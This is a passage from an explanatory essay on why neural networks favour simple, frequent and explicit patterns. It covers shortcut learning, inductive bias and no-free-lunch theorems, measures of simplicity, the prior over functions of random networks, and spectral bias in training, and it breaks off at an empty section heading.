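# Why machine learning favours simple, explicit patterns, and whether retraining can change it

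## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Several rules usually fit the same examples, so the examples alone don't determine which one the program learns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. The classifier has to tell pictures of white swans from pictures of bears. It can use colour, which is easy and works on most pictures, though not on those of polar bears, or shape, which is much harder to extract from an image but almost always right.

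Many researchers think that neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI systems, tend to learn rules like the colour rule. A stronger claim is that this tendency is one systematic bias toward whatever is simple, common and directly readable, that it comes from how people train networks rather than from any particular network, and that retraining does not remove it.

### How a network learns

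A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. For the swans and bears, the input x is a list of pixel values and the output f(x) is a score for "swan" or "bear". Training starts from a set of examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The most common loss, according to Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, is the sum of squared errors:

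L = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Classifiers more often use cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each example, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

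θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss, and η for the step size, or learning rate. In practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Any change to the parameters that lowers the loss is acceptable, and nothing in the procedure refers to swans or shapes.

A feature is a property of the input that can help to predict the label, such as colour or shape. Suppose the training pictures include no polar bears. A rule that memorises every picture fits them perfectly but is useless on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. The colour rule also fits them perfectly, and it passes a test on new pictures gathered in the same way, but it fails on pictures from the Arctic. Colour is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when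 conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) contrast shortcuts with the "intended solution", here the shape rule, which also works under the new conditions. They point out that a network cannot infer from such training data which of the two its designers intended.

Large systems usually learn in stages. Pretraining runs gradient descent on a very large, general body of data. For a language model, the data is text and the task is to predict the next word or word fragment. Fine-tuning then continues from the resulting parameters on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions politely. Fine-tuning therefore starts with whatever features the model learned in pretraining.

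### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use a setting small enough to count every possible labelling. Seven yes-or-no questions have 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of answers, and each set is an input labelled 0 or 1. If a learner sees the labels of 64 inputs, the other 64 can each still be 0 or 1, so 2⁶⁴ labellings, about 18 billion billion, fit the labels it has seen. For any one unseen input, exactly half of those labellings give a 1 and half give a 0. A learner that picks among them at random will get 32 of the 64 unseen inputs right on average, no better than tossing a coin, so the examples don't help it predict the rest.

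A cleverer way of picking does not help if every labelling is equally likely to be true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, show this with eight possible bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. After someone has tasted six of them, there are four ways the last two could turn out. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it is right about both bowls in one of these outcomes, about one bowl in two of them, and about neither in the fourth. Its error is therefore 0, ½, ½ or 1, which averages ½ whether the algorithm is sensible or absurd.

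Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many possible targets on which A does better on unseen inputs as targets on which B does. This is true even when A is cross-validation, which chooses the method that did best on held-out data, and B chooses the one that did worst. The theorem holds for a loss that counts each answer as simply right or wrong, but Wolpert notes in a working paper that under others, such as squared error, some algorithms do have an advantage from the start.

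Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorem does not show that all learning algorithms are equally good. Its averaging treats all labellings as equally likely, which they regard as equivalent to assuming that learning is impossible. If every continuation is equally likely, the seen examples carry no information about the unseen ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, add that real data look nothing like a uniform draw. Nearly all uniformly drawn datasets are patternless, while real ones have a good deal of structure, much of which recurs across subjects.

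A learner that generalizes beyond its examples needs some basis for preferring one continuation to another, and the examples cannot supply it. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, called this basis "bias". Gordon and desJardins quote his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. It is now usually called inductive bias.

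So every network has an inductive bias. The objection to the colour rule must be that the network's bias suits this task badly, though the same bias may suit another task well. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts that favouring simple solutions is generally sensible, but argues that we should be suspicious of trivial solutions to problems that have puzzled engineers for decades, because they probably rely on something superficial.

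An inductive bias can be a flat restriction. A learner that only ever fits straight lines will get y = x² wrong however much data it receives, an example from *The Technology of Outrage* (2024). It can also be a matter of degree, which Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a soft inductive bias. His running example is a polynomial with many terms, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J, and a loss with two parts:

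loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Because γ is greater than 1, a coefficient on x⁵ is penalised more heavily than an equal coefficient on x². If the data points lie on a line, many settings of the coefficients give curves that pass through all of them, and the penalty favours the plain line. If the points curve, a line fits badly enough to outweigh the penalty on the higher terms, so the fitted curve includes them.

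Neural networks resemble the polynomial more than the straight-line learner. A large enough network can represent almost any labelling, so any preference it has for simple functions must be soft. Unlike the polynomial's preference, it doesn't require a penalty written into the loss. Geirhos and colleagues trace the inductive bias to four components: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent). Removing a bias may therefore take more than new data, which can change the fitted polynomial completely without changing γ.

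### Other meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use the word for a kind of error. Imagine training the same learner on many different training sets of the same size and looking at its predictions for one input x. If g(x) is the true value, the expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = noise in the labels + (g(x) − average prediction)² + variance of the predictions

The middle term is the squared statistical bias. Variance measures how much the prediction varies from one training set to the next, and according to course notes from the University of Washington, it vanishes as the training sets grow. Models have high bias when they are too simple and high variance when they are too flexible.

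Inductive bias is a preference, and even a strong one need not cause errors. *How to Shift Bias* shows that, for a simple learner, the strongest possible inductive bias minimises variance. It also minimises statistical bias if the preference is correct, but maximises it if the preference is wrong. A classifier with a strong inductive bias towards shape would have hardly any statistical bias when classifying swans and bears.

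In public debate, "bias" mostly means unfairness. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, in a way that people usually consider unfair. The same survey describes inductive bias as a form of statistical bias, which shows how easily the terms are confused. Social and inductive bias can both affect the same system. Geirhos and colleagues recount how Amazon built a hiring tool from past human decisions and found that it preferred men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Gender was a predictive feature, and the model came to rely on it. But the unfairness came from the past decisions, and a learner with quite different inductive biases might have reproduced it. Hellström and colleagues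 similarly conclude that bias in the learning process may or may not lead to discrimination, and that its influence is sometimes good.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the claim about neural networks has five premises:

1. When several functions fit the training data, networks tend to settle on a simple one.
2. Networks learn patterns that occur often in the training data before rare ones, and learn them better.
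3. Networks represent explicit information, which a simple readout can recover, more strongly than information that is ambiguous or depends on context.
4. These preferences belong to the training paradigm, meaning the type of network, optimiser, objective and kind of data that many systems share, and not to any single system.
5. Retraining, meaning any further or repeated training within the same paradigm, from new data to fine-tuning, does not remove them.

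No single work appears to argue for all five premises. The claim combines literatures that developed separately and support it to different degrees. Premise 1 has a large literature, under the name "simplicity bias". *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency well documented, but *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as still not fully explained, and researchers measure "simple" in several different ways. Premise 2 draws on research into unbalanced data, and premise 3 on studies of what a network's internal activity encodes. Comparisons between systems bear on premise 4, and attempts at repair on premise 5.

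The swans and bears make the first three premises look like a single tendency, because colour has the advantage under each one. It is a simple function of the pixels, white bears are rare, and one can read colour off a picture without interpreting the rest of it. Other features would separate the premises. Suppose one bear in two hundred wears a red ear tag. "Red tag means bear" is about as simple as a rule can be, but the tag is rare, whereas shape is complex but present in every picture. If a network learned the ear tag well before it learned shape, that would support premise 1 and count against premise 2. Whiteness would be a context-dependent feature if it indicated a bear in snowy scenes and a swan everywhere else, however many snowy pictures the training set contained.

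Premise 2 may also not describe an inductive bias. An inductive bias favours some functions over others that fit the data equally well, but a network that has not yet learned a rare pattern does not fit the data. The loss adds up errors over examples, so a pattern present in 900 examples out of 1,000 contributes far more to the total than one present in ten. Training may fit the common pattern first because that reduces the loss fastest, in which case premise 2 could be true for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

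Premises 4 and 5 depend on at least one of the first three being true, because otherwise there would be no preference for them to be about. Even then, either could be false. For example, every network tested so far could favour simple functions because of one replaceable component they all share. The preference would then belong to that component, not to the paradigm as a whole.

Premise 5 can be read as a claim about the preference for simple rules or about the model that retraining produces. On the first reading, it adds almost nothing to premise 4. Retraining by definition leaves the paradigm unchanged, so if premise 4 is right and the preference belongs to the paradigm, the preference survives retraining. But someone who retrains a classifier wants to know whether the new model still classifies by colour. If a thousand polar bears are added to the training pictures, the colour rule no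 longer fits them. The network may then learn shape with its preference for simple rules intact, just as the polynomial bends to fit curved data while γ stays the same. On the second reading, premise 5 is therefore a strong empirical claim, and a retraining method that reliably turned colour classifiers into shape classifiers would refute it.

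## What "simple" means, and why untrained networks already favour it

Testing premise 1, that networks settle on simple functions, requires a measure of simplicity. The seven yes-or-no questions from the previous section have 128 possible sets of answers. With these in a fixed order, every labelling is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and the measure has to rank those strings by simplicity.

### Rival measures

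The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. A string of 128 zeros has a very short program, while a string of coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than the string. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so researchers use substitutes that can be calculated.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, mainly use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm. The algorithm reads a string from one end and splits it into words, adding a word to its dictionary whenever it meets a new pattern, so a repetitive string needs few words. For a string x of length n that splits into N(x) words,

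K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

A string of all zeros or all ones scores log₂(n), which is 7 for 128 inputs. The measure detects little besides repetition, so it gives the digits of π a high complexity even though a short program can print them.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compare it with several alternatives. Entropy depends only on the proportion of ones, and is 0 if all the labels agree and 1 if they split evenly. Another measure is the size of the shortest logical expression for the function, written as an OR of several ANDs. Sensitivity is the share of single-answer changes that flip the label. These measures disagree even about very plain labellings:

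| Labelling | Shortest program | Entropy | ANDs needed | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | very short | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 only if all seven answers are yes | very short | 0.07 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Copy of the last answer | very short | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Parity: 1 if the number of yeses is odd | very short | 1 | 64 | 100% |
| Typical coin-toss labelling | about 128 bits | about 1 | fewer than 64 | about 50% |

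Whether parity is simple depends on the measure. Parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even) is simple by program length, because one line of code can compute it. But it is also as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any input bit changes the output. If the outputs were chosen at random, flipping a bit would change the output only about half the time.

Another measure of simplicity, specific to neural networks, is the number of linear pieces in the function a network computes. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total z through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, outputs max(0, z), whose graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. A ReLU network therefore computes a function made of linear pieces, and fewer pieces means a simpler function. A regular sawtooth with a thousand teeth has many pieces,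 so it is complex by this measure, even though a short program can draw it.

The other measure is the weight norm, which adds up the sizes of the weights, for instance as Σθᵢ². Doubling all the weights in the last layer doubles the output without changing which class scores higher, so a single network's norm is a poor guide to the function it computes. The useful measure is the smallest norm that a network of that type needs to compute the function.

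Defining a simple function as one that networks learn easily would make Premise 1 true by definition. Valle Pérez and colleagues include a measure, "generalization complexity", that other researchers designed to predict, without training anything, how easily a function can be learned. It is the average rate at which the label flips when one answer changes, plus the average rate when two answers change.

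All these measures correlated on the functions that the networks produced, but they differed in which regularities they detected. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world data.

### The prior over functions

A network computes some function before any training, as soon as its weights have values. If the weights are random, each function f has a certain probability of turning up, called the prior over functions:

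P(f) = probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how often random weights produce each function in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, so if all were equally likely, almost certainly none would appear twice, but some appeared many times. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. On that fit, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and its probability is about 39 orders of magnitude higher than that of the rarest. The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

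A result from algorithmic information theory suggests why. Suppose someone knows the architecture and how the weights are drawn. They could in principle list every function with its probability and give the commoner ones shorter codewords, so that f gets a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program for f then needs only that codeword and a description of the architecture. So K(f) can exceed log₂(1/P(f)) by no more than roughly a constant, and a function that turns up once in a thousand draws needs only about ten bits beyond that constant. Turned round, and with a computable stand-in for K, this becomes

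P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. The bound requires, among other things, that the architecture is much easier to describe than a typical function and that many settings of the weights give the same function. It is only a ceiling. Complex functions must be rare, but simple ones need not be common, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that a network has any bias at all. It gives the shape of the bias if there is one.

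*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proves that such a bias exists when simplicity is measured by sensitivity. For a random ReLU network that classifies strings of n bits, the paper measures sensitivity by the number of bit flips needed to change a given string's class. If the bits are chosen to need as few flips as possible, the average is at least √(n/(2π ln n)), which is nearly five for n = 1,000. If they are chosen at random, the average is roughly n/3 in simulations, or over 300. For a labelling drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the corresponding averages are one and two.

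This happens because flipping one bit of an n-bit input shifts a wide network's output by only about 2/√n of its typical size. Random shifts partly cancel, so h flips move the output by about √h × 2/√n, and it takes about n/4 flips to bring the output to zero and change the class. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers, but experiments on networks with two hidden layers agreed with it closely.

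Parity changes with every bit flip, so the probability that a random network computes it shrinks exponentially as n grows, even though it has a short program. Random networks favour insensitive functions, which happen to have short programs, rather than short programs as such.

### Why the preference must be exponential

A strong preference for simple functions can still leave a network producing mostly complex ones, because there are so many more of them. The number of strings with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), then the total probability of all functions at that level is

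P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

With a = 1 the two exponentials cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With a = 0.9, a given function at K = 20 is still 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as likely as one at K = 120, but all the functions at K = 120 together are about a thousand times as likely as all those at K = 20.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether this bias matters for learning. Their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, is the preprint of the 2025 paper that introduced the seven questions above. They note that nobody had been able to vary the bias much in earlier work, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. They therefore replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Tanh units stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve when the weights are small,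 but behave more like switches when the weights are large. Small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer until the network is in what physicists call a chaotic regime. Raising σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8 therefore weakens the bias in a tanh network, but changes hardly anything in a ReLU network.

The networks had ten layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues trained them on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those, tested them on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. When the target function was simple, networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

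The σ_w = 8 networks still favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions increases with complexity, and the bias was too weak to offset this. After training, these networks typically computed something more complex than the target. Networks with σ_w = 1 had a nearly flat P(K), and their most common result was simpler than the target.

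The researchers also capped the complexity of the functions that a learner could return. Every learner did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, a learner that picks at random among the labellings that fit the training data did steadily worse. The σ_w = 1 network was barely affected, because it rarely returned the more complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

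Similar patterns appeared with photographs and handwritten digits. Tanh networks with larger weights or more layers made more errors, but their disadvantage shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex. For images, though, the researchers could only estimate the prior with a rougher measure, the density of the boundaries between classes.

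### From random networks to trained ones

Nobody trains a network by drawing random weights until one set happens to fit. Still, that procedure is a useful reference point, because it gives the Bayesian posterior, the prior restricted to functions that fit the training set S:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data. If gradient descent finds functions with these probabilities, it adds no bias of its own.

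Mingard and colleagues used this to predict what their trained networks would compute. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so a function with 10% errors fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. Multiplying this probability by the P(K) of untrained networks closely matched the complexities that trained networks reached, for both weight scales. This is good evidence against the suspicion that large weights merely disrupt gradient descent, because the prediction doesn't involve gradient descent.

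Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) had already made a more detailed comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). For each setting they trained between ten thousand and a million networks to zero training error, identified each resulting function by its labels on a test set, and counted how often it appeared. They compared these frequencies with posterior probabilities from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches networks with infinitely wide layers. The two correlated strongly for several architectures, for data ranging from handwritten digits to film reviews, and for five variants of gradient descent. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions from the tiny fraction whose probability was high. They conclude that gradient descent is not the main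 source of the bias, though the choice of optimiser and batch size had smaller effects.

### Optimiser or architecture

Peleg and Hein (2024) dispute that conclusion in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, objecting that the Gaussian process assumes infinite width and so does not describe practical networks. They instead draw random weights, keep only the networks that fit every training example, and compare those with networks trained by gradient descent. This method only works on very small training sets, because labels chosen by coin toss would match 16 examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and the odds halve with each further example.

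In 2023, Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks that fitted the training data generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein reproduced this with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Trained networks scored 83.6% on new images and random ones 82.8%. But Chiang and colleagues had started training from unusually large weights, which give large outputs. As soon as such a network classifies every example correctly, its loss and gradient are close to zero, so training nearly stops. From standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the random ones scored about the same as before. Gradient descent even improved nearly all the random networks that already fitted the data perfectly.

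Peleg and Hein found that widening the networks improved the trained ones but made no difference to the random ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Adding layers made the random networks worse and the trained ones worse or no better, and they attribute this effect to the architecture.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Random guessing would give a 50% error rate, so in Peleg and Hein's experiment the architecture alone cut the error to about 17%, and gradient descent cut it further to about 4%. Trained networks can closely follow a posterior whose probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude and still favour some functions a thousand times more than it predicts, which is enough to change the error rate considerably. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks generalise at all, not why one generalises better than another,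 and Valle Pérez and colleagues had also allowed that gradient descent might add some bias. Peleg and Hein measured accuracy and the distance between examples and the class boundary, but not the complexity of the learned functions, so the 13 percentage points that gradient descent added need not come from a preference for simplicity.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, agree that the architecture matters most, but deny that neural networks in general are biased towards simplicity. They drew random weights for many designs, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the output by how fast it varies across the grid, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm. The three measures gave largely consistent results. ReLU networks were simple at every depth and weight scale,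 but networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations became much more complex as depth or weight scale increased.

Other components also affected complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard mean and spread, made complexity independent of the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together raised it, and width had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards either slow or fast variation. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. When they repeated the random-weight experiment of Chiang and colleagues with this network, the good generalisation disappeared.

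The biases of untrained networks carried over to training. In one task, the network had to add several whole numbers, take the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4, and report whether it fell in the lower half of the range. The smaller the divisor, the faster the correct answer alternates as the sum increases. A ReLU network fitted the training data perfectly in all three versions, but generalised to new examples only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions, provided the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant, using larger constants for smaller divisors.

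Another task paired handwritten digits with a band of colour that also predicted the label. Networks that were simple before training relied on the colour. Those that started with intermediate complexity did best on the digit, and those that started out more complex did worse on it.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, appear to get the same bias from their components. Teney and colleagues generated 100-token sequences with untrained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and found them fairly repetitive. Using ReLU as the activation function made the sequences even simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Most of their other experiments used small networks. They also say their results do not rule out that gradient descent contributes to the bias.

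For premise 4, this means that "neural networks" is too broad a term, because the bias comes with particular components. Teney and colleagues suggest that those components became popular because real data are mostly simple. If so, engineers have been selecting for the bias without naming it.

### Weight norm and program length

Engineers often add an explicit pressure towards small weights, called weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a theorem about what such pressure favours. Let δ be the smallest non-zero size that a weight can have, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power p. For the network that computes f with the smallest possible norm,

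‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. Despite the title, the two quantities are therefore not equal. If the formula held exactly at a million bits, a function with a program of that length would need about 50,000 weights of the minimum size.

The proof shows how to translate networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can describe a network by listing its non-zero weights, using a logarithmic number of bits to state the position of each. A network can store a program in the pattern of its zero weights, then read it out and execute it. Both translations are equally efficient in the limit.

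The theorem makes demanding assumptions about the network, which must have weights of fixed precision and apply the same layers repeatedly, with a memory that grows as it runs, so that it can carry out any computation. The theorem also concerns the best possible network and does not show that gradient descent finds it. The result does not carry over easily to random weights. Musat shows that, as networks of this kind with independently drawn weights get larger, either almost none have a small norm or almost all never produce any output. The theorem, which is in a preprint, therefore supports weight decay as a source of simplicity bias but does not explain the bias of untrained networks.

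In networks that do not loop, a small weight norm can favour a different kind of simplicity. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a simplified network with discrete weights, whose minimum norm corresponds to the length of the shortest OR-of-ANDs expression for the function. For parity, that expression more than doubles in length with every added input, whereas a looped network of fixed size can compute parity for inputs of any length. Measured by weight norm, parity is therefore simple for the looped network but extremely complex for the one without loops.

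### Simple by which measure, compared with what

"Biased towards simplicity" arguably has no definite meaning until someone fixes a measure of simplicity and a baseline. This is true of the measure in principle. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, and as Musat notes, for finite data one could choose a language that makes any function simple. The choice of measure matters less in practice, because the usual measures mostly agree about the functions that random networks produce, though they disagree about parity.

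Disagreements about depth are harder to dismiss. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that beyond two layers, extra layers shifted random ReLU networks towards lower Lempel-Ziv complexity. Teney and colleagues found no effect of depth on ReLU networks. Peleg and Hein found that deeper random networks fit the training labels less often, and inferred that deeper networks compute more complex functions. But they did not measure complexity directly. A network that gives nearly every input the same label would also rarely fit a training set containing two classes, so their result is compatible with deeper networks computing simpler functions.

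Whether a network counts as biased towards simplicity depends even more on the baseline. The σ_w = 8 network in Mingard and colleagues' experiment is enormously biased towards simplicity compared with a uniform draw from all labellings, but biased towards complexity compared with a draw that gives every level of complexity the same chance. Against the second baseline, the σ_w = 1 network is roughly neutral. For shortcuts, the relevant baseline is the target function. The σ_w = 1 network usually learned a function that fitted all 64 training examples but was simpler than the target, like the colour rule for swans and bears.

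## Spectral bias and the order of learning

During training, a network usually fits the slowly varying parts of its target well before the quickly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. This may help explain premise 1, because a network that starts with the slow parts can sometimes fit every training example without learning the fast ones.

### Function frequency

Almost any function of a number x is a sum of sine waves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, use this example:

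f(x) = sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x)

As x goes from −π to π, the three waves complete one, three and five cycles. Function frequency is how quickly a function varies with x, so sin(5x) has the highest frequency. All three waves have an amplitude, or height, of 1.

For an image classifier, function frequency describes how fast the score changes as the pixel values change. If the function has strong high frequencies, a small change to a picture may change the answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from image frequency, which is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A photograph of a zebra has high image frequency because of the stripes, regardless of which function processes it.

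Neither depends on occurrence frequency, which is how often a pattern appears in the training data. Adding a thousand copies of one swan picture makes that picture more common but doesn't change how fast the function that separates swans from bears varies.

### Low frequencies first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, from 200 evenly spaced points. When all the waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted the lowest frequencies first. They then made the amplitude increase steadily with frequency, from 0.1 to 1, so that the highest-frequency wave contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the lowest. The network still fitted the low frequencies first.

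Rahaman and colleagues also shifted all the weights of trained networks slightly in random directions. The high-frequency waves deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency ones. They infer that only a small volume of the space of possible weights produces high frequencies. Randomly drawn weights would rarely land in that volume, so the order of learning and the prior over functions may have a common cause.

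Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, independently found the same order and named it the frequency principle. Their later paper tested it on real images, which have too many pixels for a full frequency analysis to be practical. One solution was to replace each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images. This average is the slowly varying part of the target, and the remainder is the fast part. They applied this to MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The error in the slow part fell much faster than the error in the fast part in every network they tried, including VGG16, a large image classifier.

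Not every step-by-step procedure removes low-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues solved the same equation with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, a standard technique that repeatedly corrects an approximate solution. The network removed low-frequency errors first, while the Jacobi method started with the high-frequency ones.

### Deriving the order

The usual explanation comes from following the errors through one step of gradient descent. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, which avoids a stray factor of 2. The step changes the weights by −η Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), where ∇f(xⱼ) lists how the output for example j responds to each weight. If the step is small, the errors become

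new rᵢ = rᵢ − η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, with K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced. It measures how much correcting the output for one example changes the output for another.

The linearised analysis assumes that K stays the same throughout training. Each step then multiplies the list of errors by the same matrix. For such a matrix there are certain patterns of error, called eigenvectors or modes, that multiplication by K only rescales. The scaling factor for mode k is its eigenvalue, λ_k. One training step therefore multiplies the error in that mode by 1 − ηλ_k, and t steps give

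error in mode k after t steps = (1 − ηλ_k)ᵗ × its initial error

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves that neural network training can split up in this way, with a separate rate for each mode.

A slowly varying error has a large eigenvalue, because similar inputs have similar errors and correcting one helps correct the others. If the error alternates rapidly, the corrections for neighbouring inputs mostly cancel, so the eigenvalue is small. *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020) reports that in conventional fully connected networks, the eigenvalues shrink steadily as frequency rises.

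Suppose η = 0.1. The error in a mode with λ = 1 shrinks by 10% at each step and falls to 1% of its initial value after about 44 steps. With λ = 0.01, the error shrinks by only 0.1% at each step, so about 96% of it remains after 44 steps, and reaching 1% takes about 4,600. A higher learning rate speeds up both modes up to a point, but the error in any mode grows if ηλ exceeds 2, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for all modes. With η = 1, the error in the first mode reaches zero in one step, while the second still needs about 460 steps to reach 1%.

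Real networks show gaps of this size. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) found that the time needed to learn a wave grew roughly as the square of its frequency, with measured exponents between 1.94 and 2.15 across shallow, deep and residual networks. A wave with ten times the frequency would thus take about a hundred times as long. The gap is wider in the simplified one-layer network that *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) examines, where the highest frequency learned grows only as the fourth root of the number of steps. Doubling that frequency therefore takes sixteen times as many steps.

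### When delay becomes exclusion

If λ_k is positive and the learning rate η is low enough, (1 − ηλ_k)ᵗ approaches zero as t grows. Spectral bias therefore delays the learning of high frequencies but does not by itself prevent it.

Stopping training early can keep a network from learning high-frequency patterns. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart after adding a wave to the labels as noise. When the noise had a high frequency, the error on clean labels fell early in training, then rose again as the network began to fit the noise. A network stopped when this error was lowest would have learned the digits and very little of the noise. Low-frequency noise did more damage because the network learned it along with the digits. Early stopping would equally keep a network from learning a genuine high-frequency pattern.

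Training may also stop before the network learns a high frequency, because no error remains on the examples. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and the target is sin(2π × 11x), a wave with frequency 11. At these ten points it has the same values as sin(2πx), which has frequency 1, an effect called aliasing. A network that has learned the slow wave has zero error on every example, so the gradient is zero and further training on these points changes nothing. The formula for the modes still holds, but its modes are patterns of error over the training examples, and the difference between the two waves is zero at all ten points, so no mode represents it. Adding an example at x = 0.05, where the waves have opposite values, would create an error again.

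Networks fail to learn parity for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs to a ten-bit parity function. Parity consists entirely of high frequencies, but the sample of 200 inputs contains accidental low-frequency patterns that the full set does not. The network fitted those first, and the function it learned differed from parity at almost every frequency. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, the real low-frequency patterns are strong enough to outweigh any accidental ones.

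### Limits of the linearised analysis

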